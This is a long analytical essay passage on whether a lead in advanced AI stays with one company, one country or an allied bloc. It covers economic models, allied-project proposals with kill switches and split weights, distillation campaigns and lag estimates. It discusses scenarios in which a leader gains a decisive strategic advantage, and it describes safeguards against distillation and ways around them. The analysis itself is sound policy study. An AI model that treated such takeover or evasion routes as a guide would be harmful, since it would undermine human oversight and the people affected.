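Hanson's case rests on his view that progress comes from many small improvements. A firm that makes a better drill also needs better steel, motors and software, which it buys from firms that have been improving them. In this sense the whole economy already improves itself, with each firm contributing a small part. A firm that cut itself off would have to match everyone else's work alone.

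Suppose 20 AI companies each find 50 useful improvements a year. A company that trades with all the others gets 1,000, while one that refuses to trade gets its own 50 plus whatever the others publish. In Kokotajlo's model, a company that hoarded its discoveries did well because every discovery was either secret or free to all. In Hanson's account, companies sell their discoveries, so one that sells nothing has less money to buy what others know.

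Christiano raised a similar objection with Kokotajlo. A company that sells its technology can spend the revenue on compute and further research, so a secretive rival should fall behind. Kokotajlo had counted on investors to support a leading project, but he accepted that this is harder in a boom, because those who can afford the project one year may be relatively poor a few years later. He thought a government could get around this by taxing the booming economy, which a company cannot do, and spending the money on a project that kept its discoveries secret.

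Hanson's argument would fail if one discovery were worth more than thousands of others. He points out that citations are distributed among papers in much the same way across academic fields, which suggests that a few breakthroughs dominate AI research no more than they dominate other fields. This is weak evidence, because citations measure how much attention a paper gets, not how much it improves an AI.

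Yudkowsky objected that an improvement to one AI might be useless in another. That looks less convincing now than it did in 2008, since most leading language models share the same basic design, the transformer. McCandlish declined to explain Anthropic's speed-up because it could give others a roadmap, which implied that the company's methods would work elsewhere but also explained why Anthropic would not share them. Kokotajlo's *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* lists other ways for a leader to protect its position, such as lobbying for regulations that make it harder for new firms to enter. Talented staff and investors may also prefer whichever company is ahead.

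### Using a technology more widely than anyone else

Even a country that kept its best AI to itself might gain less from it than a country that used slightly older AI everywhere. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding makes the historical case for this in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that the benefits of general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which are useful in almost every industry, build up over decades as firms reorganise their work around them, and go mainly to the country that adopts the technology most widely. He thinks the common account, in which a country rises by dominating a new industry and collecting the profits before others can enter, is a poor guide to these technologies. He therefore puts less weight on star inventors than on how many engineers and technicians a country trains.

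In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States overtook Britain as the leading industrial economy. Ding credits the large number of American mechanical engineers, who spread machine-made, interchangeable parts through many industries. In the 1980s, Japan led in consumer electronics and parts of the semiconductor industry, and many Americans feared that it would overtake the United States. Ding argues that it did not because the United States spread computers more widely through its economy.

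If AI follows this pattern, an eight-month lead in building models will matter little to a country whose hospitals and factories take ten years to use them well. A country that got the same models eight months later could still gain more by putting them to good use sooner.

Ding's argument is about how a technology spreads through an economy, whereas Hanson's is about how know-how spreads between competitors. On Ding's account, one country may still pull far ahead, but it may not be the one that invented the technology.

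The argument is also weaker for a takeoff lasting months, because Ding's cases took decades. Earlier technologies spread slowly partly because skilled people were scarce, and an AI that could do an engineer's work would ease that shortage. The inventing country might also gain a military advantage without changing the rest of its economy.

### When a head start lasts

Sytsma's RAND study *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) uses an economic model to examine when an early lead in artificial general intelligence, defined as AI that can fully replace human labour, becomes lasting dominance. According to the study's companion post of the same title, Britain's monopoly on machinery and American dominance in semiconductors both eroded. Many people expected the same in AI after January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which appeared to match the best American models at a fraction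 of the cost. But a country could match its rival's models and still fall behind economically.

Sytsma's model has two blocs, a leader and a follower. It tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it, and their hardware. The leader starts with an advantage that lasts between 3 and 24 months and then fades. If hardware is plentiful, what happens next depends on two equations:

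- yearly change in the quality gap = a × quality gap + b × use gap
- yearly change in the use gap = c × quality gap + d × use gap

The parameter a is negative if copying closes the quality gap faster than the leader's own AI widens it. At −0.14, copying alone would halve the gap in about five years. A positive value represents an intelligence explosion. The parameter b measures how much a bloc learns from using AI widely, and c measures how much better AI leads to wider use. Sytsma always set d to be negative because he assumed that late adopters tend to catch up.

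The lead fades only if a + d is less than zero and a × d is greater than b × c. In one of Sytsma's examples, a and d are both −0.25, b is 0.05 and c is 0.1. Here a × d is 0.0625 and b × c is 0.005, so the follower catches up. In another, a and d are both −0.2, but b and c are both 0.9. Now a × d is 0.04 and b × c is 0.81, so the lead grows even though copying is fast and there is no intelligence explosion.

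Scarce hardware slows the leader at first but can later protect its lead. A richer bloc can buy more chips and build more data centres, which lets it use its AI more, learn more from that use, and become richer still.

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with parameter values drawn at random from wide ranges, because nobody knows the true values. The follower caught up in about a fifth of the runs. In about half, the leader's income per person reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years, which would require it to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster. In the remaining runs the gap widened slowly, and the leader was on average about 30% richer after 20 years. A longer head start made the eventual gap larger but hardly changed how often the follower caught up.

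These shares depend on the ranges Sytsma chose, so they are not probabilities. He drew a evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about five runs in eight assumed an intelligence explosion from the start. Those runs produced 1,942 of the 2,024 cases with a 100-fold gap. Of the roughly 1,500 runs without an explosion, 82, or about one in 18, produced such a gap, and the follower caught up in more than half. The results therefore support Hanson's view more than the totals suggest, unless AI research speeds itself up faster than rivals can copy it.

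The model cannot settle whether the lead would spread across borders, because the two sides dispute one of its assumptions. To set the upper limit for a, Sytsma assumed that a quarter of the leader's software speed-up would survive copying by rivals. He also kept the strength of copying constant however large the gap became. He noted that if copying grew stronger as the gap widened, leads that grow without limit in his model would level off, though at a very large size. He left out trade between the blocs, apart from capital flows. Trade is central to Hanson's argument, and Sytsma thought it could either widen or narrow the gap.

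Sytsma concluded that people who expect leads to fade and people who expect them to last are both partly right. He also found that timing matters. In some runs, he imposed tight restrictions on the leader's chips and hardware once it was five times as rich as the follower. The strongest restrictions prevented a 100-fold gap in 93% of the cases without an intelligence explosion, but in only 12% of those with one.

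### Whether copying could keep up

Kokotajlo disputes the argument that leads spread, saying that copying happens at human speed. He made this point about spies and leakers in 2019 and has since extended it to products. Engineers who buy and reverse-engineer a foreign machine need about as long during an intelligence explosion as at any other time. If they take a year and the leader is advancing at 100 times the normal speed, the leader meanwhile makes a century of ordinary progress, and the copy is obsolete before it reaches the market. He also expects spying to become less useful as AIs take over the research, because fewer people will know anything worth stealing.

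This works if the copiers are people without advanced AI. If they have it, they copy faster too. Their task may even be easier than the leader's, since the finished product shows them what is possible. When OpenAI announced its o1 model in 2024, it published a chart showing that the model did better when it had more computing time to answer. The chart did not explain how to build o1, but it gave competitors a good idea of what to try.

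The table shows how much the copiers' speed matters if the leader is advancing at 100 times the normal speed and people without AI need a year to copy a product.

| Copiers' speed | Time to copy | Leader's progress in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1 year | 100 ordinary years |
| 10 times normal | 5 weeks | 10 ordinary years |
| 50 times normal | 1 week | 2 ordinary years |
| 100 times normal | 4 days | 1 ordinary year |

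In the last row, the copiers are no further behind in ordinary years of progress than they would be if nobody had advanced AI. The gap depends on how many times faster the leader is than the copiers. The table understates how far behind the copiers would be, because AI cannot speed up every part of copying a physical product. They may still have to wait for machine tools to arrive or a factory to be built.

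Kokotajlo accepts that copying could be almost 100 times as fast if other countries had AI as good as the leader's, but he doubts that they would. Using the speeds in *AI 2027*, he estimated that a project six months behind would do research at about a hundredth of the leader's speed, the same ratio as in the table's first row. He called this an eyeballed figure, and it depends on the scenario's assumption of a very fast takeoff. Research has not yet sped up nearly that much. If METR is right that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled, a competitor still working at the earlier pace would be moving about half as fast.

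Open-weight models help copiers because nobody can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. But copiers get only the abilities that some company was willing to publish, while the leader may be using a better model in-house. Copiers also need chips, and a country with few of them can run only a few copies of even an excellent open model, while the leader may have millions at work. Open-weight models would therefore keep a lead short only if they stayed close to the best private models and copiers had enough compute to run them.

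Copiers might also be able to buy access to the leader's AI. If two American companies are equally advanced, each has a reason to sell to foreign customers before the other does, and a German manufacturer could use either company's AI to copy American products. A single company with no close rival could refuse to sell, or forbid customers to use its AI for copying. So a lead shared by several companies may be harder to keep inside a country than one held by a single company, unless the government restricts what they sell abroad.

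The spread of AI might also matter after the intelligence explosion ends. AI software cannot improve without limit, and when its progress slows, followers should eventually have AI about as good as the leader's. If building new factories and robots takes many years, followers would still have time to catch up in the physical economy. Kokotajlo expects the leader to start building factories during the explosion and to use its remaining months ahead to sabotage or outmanoeuvre its rivals. Whether followers can catch up therefore depends largely on how quickly superhuman AI could expand a country's industry, which is untested.

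## The view that allied countries should build it together

Some people want allied countries to build advanced AI together, so that no single company or country controls it. Several governments would fund and oversee the project, and its nearest serious rival would be outside the alliance.

The United States relies on its allies for much of what it needs to build advanced AI. American companies design the leading chips, but TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, using machines from ASML in the Netherlands. Britain and Canada have skilled AI researchers and close intelligence ties with Washington, and Canada, France and Scandinavia have cheap electricity. Supporters also think a project that answers to several elected governments would be more legitimate than one that answers to a single president or chief executive.

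Adding allies would lengthen the lead only if they sped up the work or kept something from rivals outside the group. If the best Chinese company were eight months behind the best American one, Britain joining would not by itself change that gap. The allies' computing power would add little, because the United States and China host about 90% of the world's supercomputing capacity, according to *Capability club*, a proposal from the European Council on Foreign Relations. The chipmaking machines made by the Dutch company ASML are much harder to replace, so a Dutch refusal to sell them to a rival could matter more than Dutch data centres.

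### A partnership like the F-35 programme

People often call the idea "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, found the comparison misleading. CERN can include rival states because its physics has little military use, whereas he considered a joint AI project with China neither feasible nor desirable. He preferred the example of the F-35 fighter, which Lockheed Martin builds for the United States and a group of allies. The allies joined in three tiers, reflecting how much they paid, how much technology they received and how soon they got their aircraft. He acknowledged that the programme is notorious for delays and cost overruns.

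In 2024 Belfield put the cost of training a frontier model at $10 million to $100 million. He expected it to reach $10 billion to $100 billion within a decade, with the data centre costing about ten times as much. At that price, only the largest companies, a government or a group of governments could afford one. He ranked these three options on seven properties, with 1 as the best:

| Property | Private companies | One national project | US-led allied project |
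|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure against theft | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Avoids a race | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Hard to misuse | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Private companies come last on safety because competition pushes them to release models early, but they are the most feasible option because they already exist. A national project could have the best security, but other countries might expect the country running it to use the AI against them, and respond by racing or threatening war. Belfield thought that several governments working together would find it harder to misuse the AI or secretly plan a surprise attack, which would reassure their rivals.

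These rankings are Belfield's own judgements, and the one for peacefulness is easy to dispute. Belfield conceded that adversaries could feel threatened, and China might find a bloc that controls every advanced chip factory more threatening than the United States alone. Feasibility also deserves more weight than each of the other six criteria, since the allied project's other advantages depend on governments agreeing to it.

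Belfield's plan would begin with a pilot. The members would order the next generation of AI chips in advance and use them to train a frontier model, probably in the United States and under American security. If the pilot worked, they would build a larger cluster every year or two and eventually absorb the remaining private and national projects, though Belfield did not propose banning those projects. Chipmakers would sell their best chips to the partnership first, perhaps exclusively, and everyone else would get them once the partnership had moved on to newer ones.

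People in member countries would use the models online, or licensed organisations in each country would run copies under monitoring. Member governments would have less say over what the project did. Belfield expected the US government to make the decisions and consult the others, because requiring unanimity could cause deadlock and majority voting could leave it outvoted. An ally would have to rely on the terms it negotiated before joining and on its freedom to leave.

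### An Intelsat for AGI

Forethought, a research organisation, proposed giving allies formal votes, on the model of Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. Its *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argued that Intelsat is a better model than CERN or the Manhattan Project because people will probably use artificial general intelligence (AGI) mainly for commerce, rather than for war or science.

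Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), presented as work in progress, sets out the detailed plan, which has nine founding members. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence as the Five Eyes, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany are essential to the chip industry. Forethought left Taiwan out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join. Taiwan and China could both buy shares later.

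| Shareholder | Share of the project |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The eight other founders together | 15% |
| All countries "in good standing" | 10% |
| Other buyers, including companies | 23% |

Votes would be proportional to shares, but companies and individuals would have no votes. The United States could therefore decide ordinary matters alone. Major decisions would include which company builds the AI, what principles it must follow, and when to deploy it or release its weights. These would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. With nine founders, any four of America's eight partners could block a major decision. The United States could block any decision, because the others could not form a majority without it.

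The draft treaty in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* leaves out the requirement for the founders' agreement and requires only two-thirds of the votes. If companies bought the whole 23% on offer and their shares were not counted in votes, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 percentage points, or about 68%, enough to take every major decision alone.

Forethought added physical safeguards in case a member broke the agreement. Half the data centres would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding country could shut them all down. The project would also encrypt the model's weights so that at least six of the nine founders would have to cooperate to unlock them. One way to do this is Shamir's secret sharing, which hides a key in a curve that takes six points to determine. Each founder would hold one point,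 and five founders together would learn nothing about the key.

Members would have to stop competing with the project. They would need its approval to train a model with more than 10^27 computing operations, about 50 times Belfield's figure for GPT-4, and would have to accept checks that the model could not do much AI research by itself. Countries outside the project would be "in good standing" if they verifiably kept to the same limit and did not attack members. They would receive some of the profits, access to the models the project chose to offer, trade in AI-made products, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that refused would lose all AI-related trade.

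If the plan worked, the bloc's lead would depend on one project, with nobody else in the bloc close behind because they would all have promised not to compete. The rules might also fail to stop the countries that matter most, since a government that expected superintelligence to determine who runs the world might accept a loss of trade to get it first.

Forethought gave several reasons for the United States to join anyway, including shared costs, foreign talent and a guaranteed supply of chips. American allies could also threaten to withhold chip equipment, sell it to China or build a rival AI project of their own. Belfield considered a similar threat, but noted that Japan and South Korea depend on American military protection. Forethought admitted that such threats look far-fetched now, but thought they would become more plausible if leaders believed superintelligence was close.

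Forethought tentatively preferred this plan to an American project, regulated private development or a project under the United Nations. In a footnote to the later text, the author is more hesitant, because he or she had come to expect a smaller intelligence explosion from software alone and thought companies might solve the main safety problems for ordinary commercial reasons.

### What allies had agreed by the end of 2026

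The nearest thing to a bloc is Pax Silica, an American-led grouping that covers the AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Seven countries signed its declaration in December 2025, and ITIF counted 25 signatories by August 2026 (*Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution*, 2026). One of them is the EU, for which the European Commission signed on 25 June (*Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026).

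Signatories of the *Pax Silica Declaration* encourage partnerships in areas including frontier models, and promise to "endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the technology. The declaration does not oblige a government to share a model, pay for one or stop training its own. Mondaq's *A Pax Silica Cheat Sheet For Business Cocktails And Other Occasions* notes that the declaration is not a treaty and does not appear to be binding. Taiwan takes part without having signed.

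The text has also become softer. The original, which NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* printed in full, called for data centres and networks free from the control of "countries or entities of concern". The version on the Lithuanian government's website omits that phrase and replaces "coercive dependencies" with "excessive dependencies". Members now include Kazakhstan, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, so the group is much looser than the liberal democracies Belfield had in mind.

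On 15 November 2026, ten members signed a further declaration in San Francisco, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces. They agreed on what counts as sensitive technology and resolved to set up working groups, including one on the security of superintelligence. The Netherlands and the EU did not sign. According to a footnote, some participants use "super intelligence" to mean "artificial intelligence", so the signatories had not agreed on which technology they meant to secure.

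The US government also encourages its partners to build on American technology. The Atlantic Council's *Allies and partners* describes the American AI Export Program, under which leading AI companies in partner countries would become part of the American supply chain. This would give allies more AI, but no vote on what American companies build.

### Building without the United States

ECFR proposed a different bloc, made up of the EU, Britain, Canada, India, Japan, South Korea and Australia, which would pool the cost of frontier AI. Its main argument was that countries that depend on American or Chinese models are vulnerable to coercion. The case became more urgent in June 2026, when Washington barred foreigners from two American models. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht (2026) concluded that no ally could rely on American frontier AI. He still preferred to bargain for access, but thought allies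 would have to make a serious attempt to compete at the frontier if it proved decisive and America stayed this volatile.

European governments have started several shared projects, all well short of that. On 2 December, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Finland and Luxembourg launched a non-profit laboratory, the European Future AI Initiative. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* reports that its first phase should bring in more than €1 billion in money, computing time and engineering help. The seven governments are considering contributing 100 million hours of graphics-processor time a year, enough to run about 11,400 processors around the clock. Belfield estimated that a cluster for GPT-4's generation of models needed 10,000 leading chips and one for the next generation 100,000. The laboratory would therefore have roughly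 enough for a model of GPT-4's 2023 generation if it used the whole allowance at once. It plans to work on models of the physical world and other research that companies find too speculative. Operations should begin in the second quarter of 2027.

The European Commission has also chosen a consortium to build an open model with more than 400 billion parameters in all 24 official EU languages, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan for multilingual AI dominance through open-source innovation*. The EU is offering up to €10 billion of public money for as many as seven large AI data centres, according to Avcioglu's *EU launches tender for up to 7 AI gigafactories* (2026). The EU expects to award the contracts in early 2027, and the sites would open within 18 months of signing. Canada has joined the EU's supercomputer network, so its researchers can apply to use a powerful machine in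 Germany, according to BetaKit's *Canada to join European supercomputer program, collaborate on tech priorities*.

Governments are committing money and computing time to these projects, but under the announced terms no government gives up the right to train a rival model. The resources also remain divided among several projects. Even if allies eventually combined them, they would start well behind the American companies.

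Many allied governments therefore still depend on American companies for access to the most advanced AI models. Britain's AI Security Institute has agreements to test models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others, and its evaluation of Claude Mythos in April 2026 attracted interest from other countries, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). That summer, for the first time, Anthropic did not give the institute its latest model, according to an opinion article in The National, *As Trump’s America goes it alone on AI* (2026).

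In June, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for an American-led coalition to deal with AI risks, and Canada's prime minister reportedly agreed that the United States could lead one. That same week, a policy advocate at a private meeting in Ottawa said that people working on frontier models in California doubted the American government's good faith, according to BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*. Britain and Canada renewed their AI security partnership in October, but the text in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain* covers standards, information-sharing and testing, not a joint model. Twenty countries and the EU separately called for controls on frontier models, without Britain, in what Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) described as "just a call to action".

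### Slow decisions, leaks and broken promises

The most common objection is that a committee of governments would move too slowly. Forethought replies that allies need a say in only a few decisions, while the United States could run the project from day to day. But one of those is when to deploy a model, which might be the most urgent decision. Delay during an intelligence explosion would harm a coalition as much as a single government, though the harm also depends on how far ahead the project is. Forethought wants a lead long enough to pause for months at that stage, so its plan allows for some delay. If the lead were short, a rival could overtake the bloc before its members reached a decision.

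More members also mean more people who could leak secrets. Belfield gave the example of Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee with British citizenship who was perhaps the Soviet Union's most important spy in the Manhattan Project, but added that several American citizens had spied on it too. He proposed keeping the computers in the United States, under American guards, with security rules like those the Five Eyes already use. In the online discussion of *Intelsat as a model for international AGI governance*, one commenter suggested keeping membership small and giving founders only encrypted pieces of the weights. The commenter also argued that a country with a share in the project would have less reason to build its own AI, or to publish one that anyone could copy. Security precautions would slow the work, because researchers might have to give up their phones, foreign travel and many of their usual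 tools.

Allies have more reason to fear that the United States would shut them out once the AI worked. Britain and Canada contributed research and scientists to the Manhattan Project, and after the war the United States excluded them from decisions and denied them the bomb. In Belfield's plan, an unhappy ally can leave, but leaving is a much weaker threat after the project has succeeded.

Forethought designed its kill switches and split weights for that moment, though it was unsure whether splitting them was technically feasible. The project would have to unlock a model to run it, and half the computers would be in the United States, where the government could try to copy the weights or disable the switches. Forethought doubted Washington would accept kill switches. It suggested letting each founder own some of the chips and destroy its share if the others cheated, but the United States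 would still have the rest.

### A coalition that ends up in charge of the world

A coalition that outpaces everyone else in building AI might also become strong enough to rule them. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) notes that whoever builds the first AGI must decide whose instructions it will follow, and the obvious choice is the project's own board. If an intelligence explosion then produced superintelligence, the board might gain a decisive strategic advantage. It could disarm other countries and stop rival projects, or give power back. Either way, it would be deciding for everyone, as a world government would. Forethought considers this one of several possibilities and thinks competitors might instead catch up quickly.

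An allied project could make this outcome more likely. A government can seize a company that becomes too powerful, and other countries can threaten a single country with war or refuse to sell it chip equipment. A coalition that includes the equipment suppliers has less to fear from either threat, and the same membership lengthens its lead.

Forethought accepts this and relies on checks inside the coalition, where the other members could resist if one became authoritarian. It also prefers a coalition of democracies to a project that includes every country, partly because it thinks the United States would never accept the latter. It cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join. Citizens' opinions are weak evidence of what their governments would do with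 superintelligence. Forethought concedes that its founding group is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population.

It would fix each country's share of the votes in advance, so that nobody could gain power by creating millions of digital citizens. The arrangement would be temporary, with a permanent one due within five years of AGI or in 2045, whichever came first. But if the project had already gained a decisive strategic advantage, no outsider could enforce that deadline. The United States could also use its 52% of the votes to block any new terms it disliked.

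## Whether know-how reaches rivals at home sooner than rivals abroad

The country view, unlike the company view, predicts that a leader's domestic rivals will catch up well before its foreign ones. Since late 2024, leading American companies have usually matched one another's best public models in about two months, while Chinese companies have taken six or seven. This supports the country view, but it doesn't prove that know-how spreads more slowly across borders, because American companies also have far more compute. A Chinese company might learn a method just as early and still take longer to use it.

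### How know-how leaves a company

| Channel | Does it stop at the border? |
|---|---|
| Researchers changing jobs or talking to friends | Mostly |
| Published papers and open-weight models | No |
| Training data that suppliers sell to several companies | No, but poorer buyers tend to get it later |
| Working out a method from a finished product | No |
| Training on another model's answers | Only if the model's owner can keep foreign users out |
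| Theft | No, and a foreign government may be better at it than a domestic company |

An engineer who leaves OpenAI for Anthropic can keep the same home and friends, but one who leaves for DeepSeek has to change countries and usually take a pay cut. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) put junior research scientists' pay at around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and between $100,000 and $200,000 at DeepSeek. It also noted that the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions tend to stay. That may be changing. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, more than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degrees in China, and a growing number of them now work there.

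A finished product reaches rivals abroad as soon as the company releases it. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release and with limited public information. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several companies released their own reasoning models within months. But even a rival that understood a new method immediately would have to train a new model, which takes perhaps three months, and run experiments to find out which details matter. A company with little compute can run fewer of these experiments.

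Papers and open-weight models reach rivals abroad as easily as rivals at home, but they help leaders as well as followers. OpenAI can also use the methods DeepSeek has published for saving compute.

Know-how also spreads through suppliers. AI companies buy data sets and practice tasks to train their models, and the richest companies pay a premium for the newest material. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out that suppliers often sell the same material more widely and far more cheaply a few months later. This helps followers in any country, but American followers can better afford to buy early.

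Theft is the way of spreading know-how most likely to favour a foreign rival, because a government can steal secrets for its own companies. Harris and Harris thought China was already doing this on a large scale, but Chinese public models stayed months behind through 2026. Perhaps Chinese spies had not obtained the best models, or Chinese companies lacked the chips to make full use of them, or those companies were using stolen secrets without showing it.

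### Copying a model's answers

A company can also learn from a rival's model through distillation, which means asking it millions of questions and training its own model on the answers. In testimony to a US Senate committee, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) cited Anthropic's report that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used over 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million such exchanges with Claude. OpenAI and Google also reported campaigns by Chinese companies. In September, a campaign by Alibaba reached 151 million exchanges, according to ChinaTalk.

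Distillation doesn't require access to a model's weights, so securing the weights doesn't prevent it. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, added that once one Chinese developer succeeds, others can freely distil from its model. If so, a single successful campaign could help a whole country's industry.

It is less clear how much distillation helps. Epoch AI examined smaller models that researchers had trained on the answers of DeepSeek's R1. On a set of graduate-level science questions, R1 scored 71.5%, a distilled model of nearly the same size scored 62.1%, and one about a fifth as large scored 49.1%. The training used around four billion tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process, while MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. Epoch guessed that distillation could give a company the results of several times as much compute, though probably not ten times as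 much.

Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* was more sceptical. It described the effect of the campaigns Anthropic reported as very mixed, and most distillation as a fairly ordinary way of cleaning up training data.

American companies are now working together to try to close this channel to foreigners. Fudan University relayed a Bloomberg report from April 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing information to detect copying by Chinese competitors. Anthropic and OpenAI also hide their models' full reasoning from users. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its safeguards have cut the data copiers collect by 90% to 99%. OpenAI says its own testers' attempts to recover hidden reasoning now succeed less than 1% of the time, down from 54%.

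These are the companies' own figures, and Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around the safeguards. ChinaTalk describes a grey market in China that resells access to Claude through foreign intermediaries. Hiding a model's reasoning also does little to protect its programming skills, because customers have to see the code they asked for and the steps the model took on their computers.

If the restrictions work, they will slow foreign companies much more than domestic ones. By November 2026, Ahmed (2026) was warning in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the Chinese lag could grow to nine months, partly because of the crackdown on distillation.

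### Who catches up first

Epoch AI combines the results of more than 50 tests into one score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-5 scores 150, and since September 2024 the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year. American companies set every record from March 2023 to June 2026.

GPT-4 held the record for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus beat it in February 2024. Epoch AI found that seventeen models led the index from then until June 2026, and that the median one led for about seven weeks. The lead passed between companies less often than between models, because a company often beat its own record. For example, OpenAI held the record from April to November 2025 with four models in a row, the longest-lasting of which led for 61 days.

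A better measure of a company's lead is how long another company took to match it. Epoch treats two models as equal if their scores are within one point. The table applies that rule to Epoch's June 2026 scores for five of the records and uses Epoch's own figures for GPT-4.

| Record-setting model | Released | First match by another American company | First match by a Chinese company |
|---|---|---|---|
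| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 12 months | 14 months |
| o1 (OpenAI) | December 2024 | 2 months | 5 months |
| o3 (OpenAI) | April 2025 | 2 months | 8 months |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 3 months | 8 months |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | November 2025 | 1 month | 6 months |
| GPT-5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | April 2026 | 2 months | None by mid-June 2026 |

Without OpenAI, the United States would have had little advantage in 2023, because Chinese companies matched GPT-4 only about two months after Anthropic did. But for the four record-setting models from o1 to Gemini 3 Pro, another American company took about two months on average to catch up, while a Chinese company took between six and seven. This is the pattern of nation-level locality.

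The sample is small, and a one-point margin is narrow when the uncertainty range for a single model can be ten points wide. The index also leaves out models with too few test results, so some rivals may have caught up sooner than the table shows.

Epoch's own comparison of the two countries gives a similar result. For each day since 2023, Epoch calculated how long it had been since the best American model scored no higher than the best Chinese model did that day. The gap averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. The comparison ended in December 2025, but the same method gives a gap of about six months for the June 2026 scores.

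### Estimates from seven weeks to eight months

The US government's AI testing centre, CAISI (2026), estimated in May that the best Chinese model it had tested, DeepSeek V4 Pro, was about eight months behind the frontier. It used a statistical method from school examinations that estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty, then calculates the model's chance of solving the task from the gap between them. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, which means that DeepSeek V4 Pro would have about a 7% chance of solving a task that GPT-5.5 had an even chance of solving.

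On DeepSeek's own tests, its model was only about two months behind. Much of the disagreement between DeepSeek and CAISI comes from the choice of tests. On a public set of competition mathematics problems, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On an unpublished CAISI test of translating programs between computer languages, they scored 44% and 78%. Developers can train a model on public tests or similar questions, so an unpublished test is a better guide to general ability. CAISI also chose its tests before it saw the results.

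Still, CAISI is an American government agency assessing a Chinese competitor, and its estimate is at the high end.

The best evidence for a shorter gap came in July 2026, when Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on front-end coding, which builds the parts of software that users see. These rankings come from Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. Kimi K3 also ranked above Claude Opus 4.8 for text, seven weeks after Anthropic released that model. Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who thought the model had overturned the belief that China was six to eight months behind.

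Kimi K3 did much worse at hacking. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested models on a 32-step attack against a simulated company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models got through 28.5 steps. The testers also gave the models 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser and asked them to build working attacks. The best American models gained full control in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none.

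These were preliminary tests of one skill. The Decoder reported that Britain's AI Security Institute had earlier estimated that open models were four to seven months behind on the same skill, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025. Kimi K3 could therefore be weeks behind at making a web page and much further behind at breaking into a network. In ChinaTalk's view, Chinese companies had copied most in software engineering and were closest to American companies there, which would help to explain such uneven results.

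Percentage gaps are the least useful estimates. Stanford University's AI Index found that the gap between the best American and Chinese models had shrunk to 2.7% by March 2026, according to The Next Web (2026). The figure compares Arena ratings of 1,503 and 1,464, but these ratings have no natural zero, so a percentage difference means very little. A 39-point lead means voters would prefer the American model about 56% of the time, which doesn't indicate how many months China would need to catch up. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) described a gap of around 3% as the lowest on record, although Stanford's March figure was lower.

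Qian wrote in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* in December that Chinese models had consistently trailed in evaluations over the past year. The evidence as a whole supports a lag of roughly six to eight months in general ability and a much smaller one in some popular uses.

### Know-how or compute

American companies might catch up sooner than Chinese ones because know-how reaches them sooner, or because they have more compute. 80,000 Hours puts US AI computing power at roughly 16 times China's. *AI 2027* assumed a ratio of only seven to one for August 2027.

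ChinaTalk also cites a 16-fold American advantage in compute, but that figure compares the leading companies of each country and includes the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. It comes from IFP, an American think tank, which tried to separate the effects of compute and copying. Based on how abilities have risen with compute in the past, IFP estimated that the compute advantage alone should produce an American lead of about 13 months. It then estimated that distillation halves that lead, to about six and a half months, which is close to the lag that Epoch measured.

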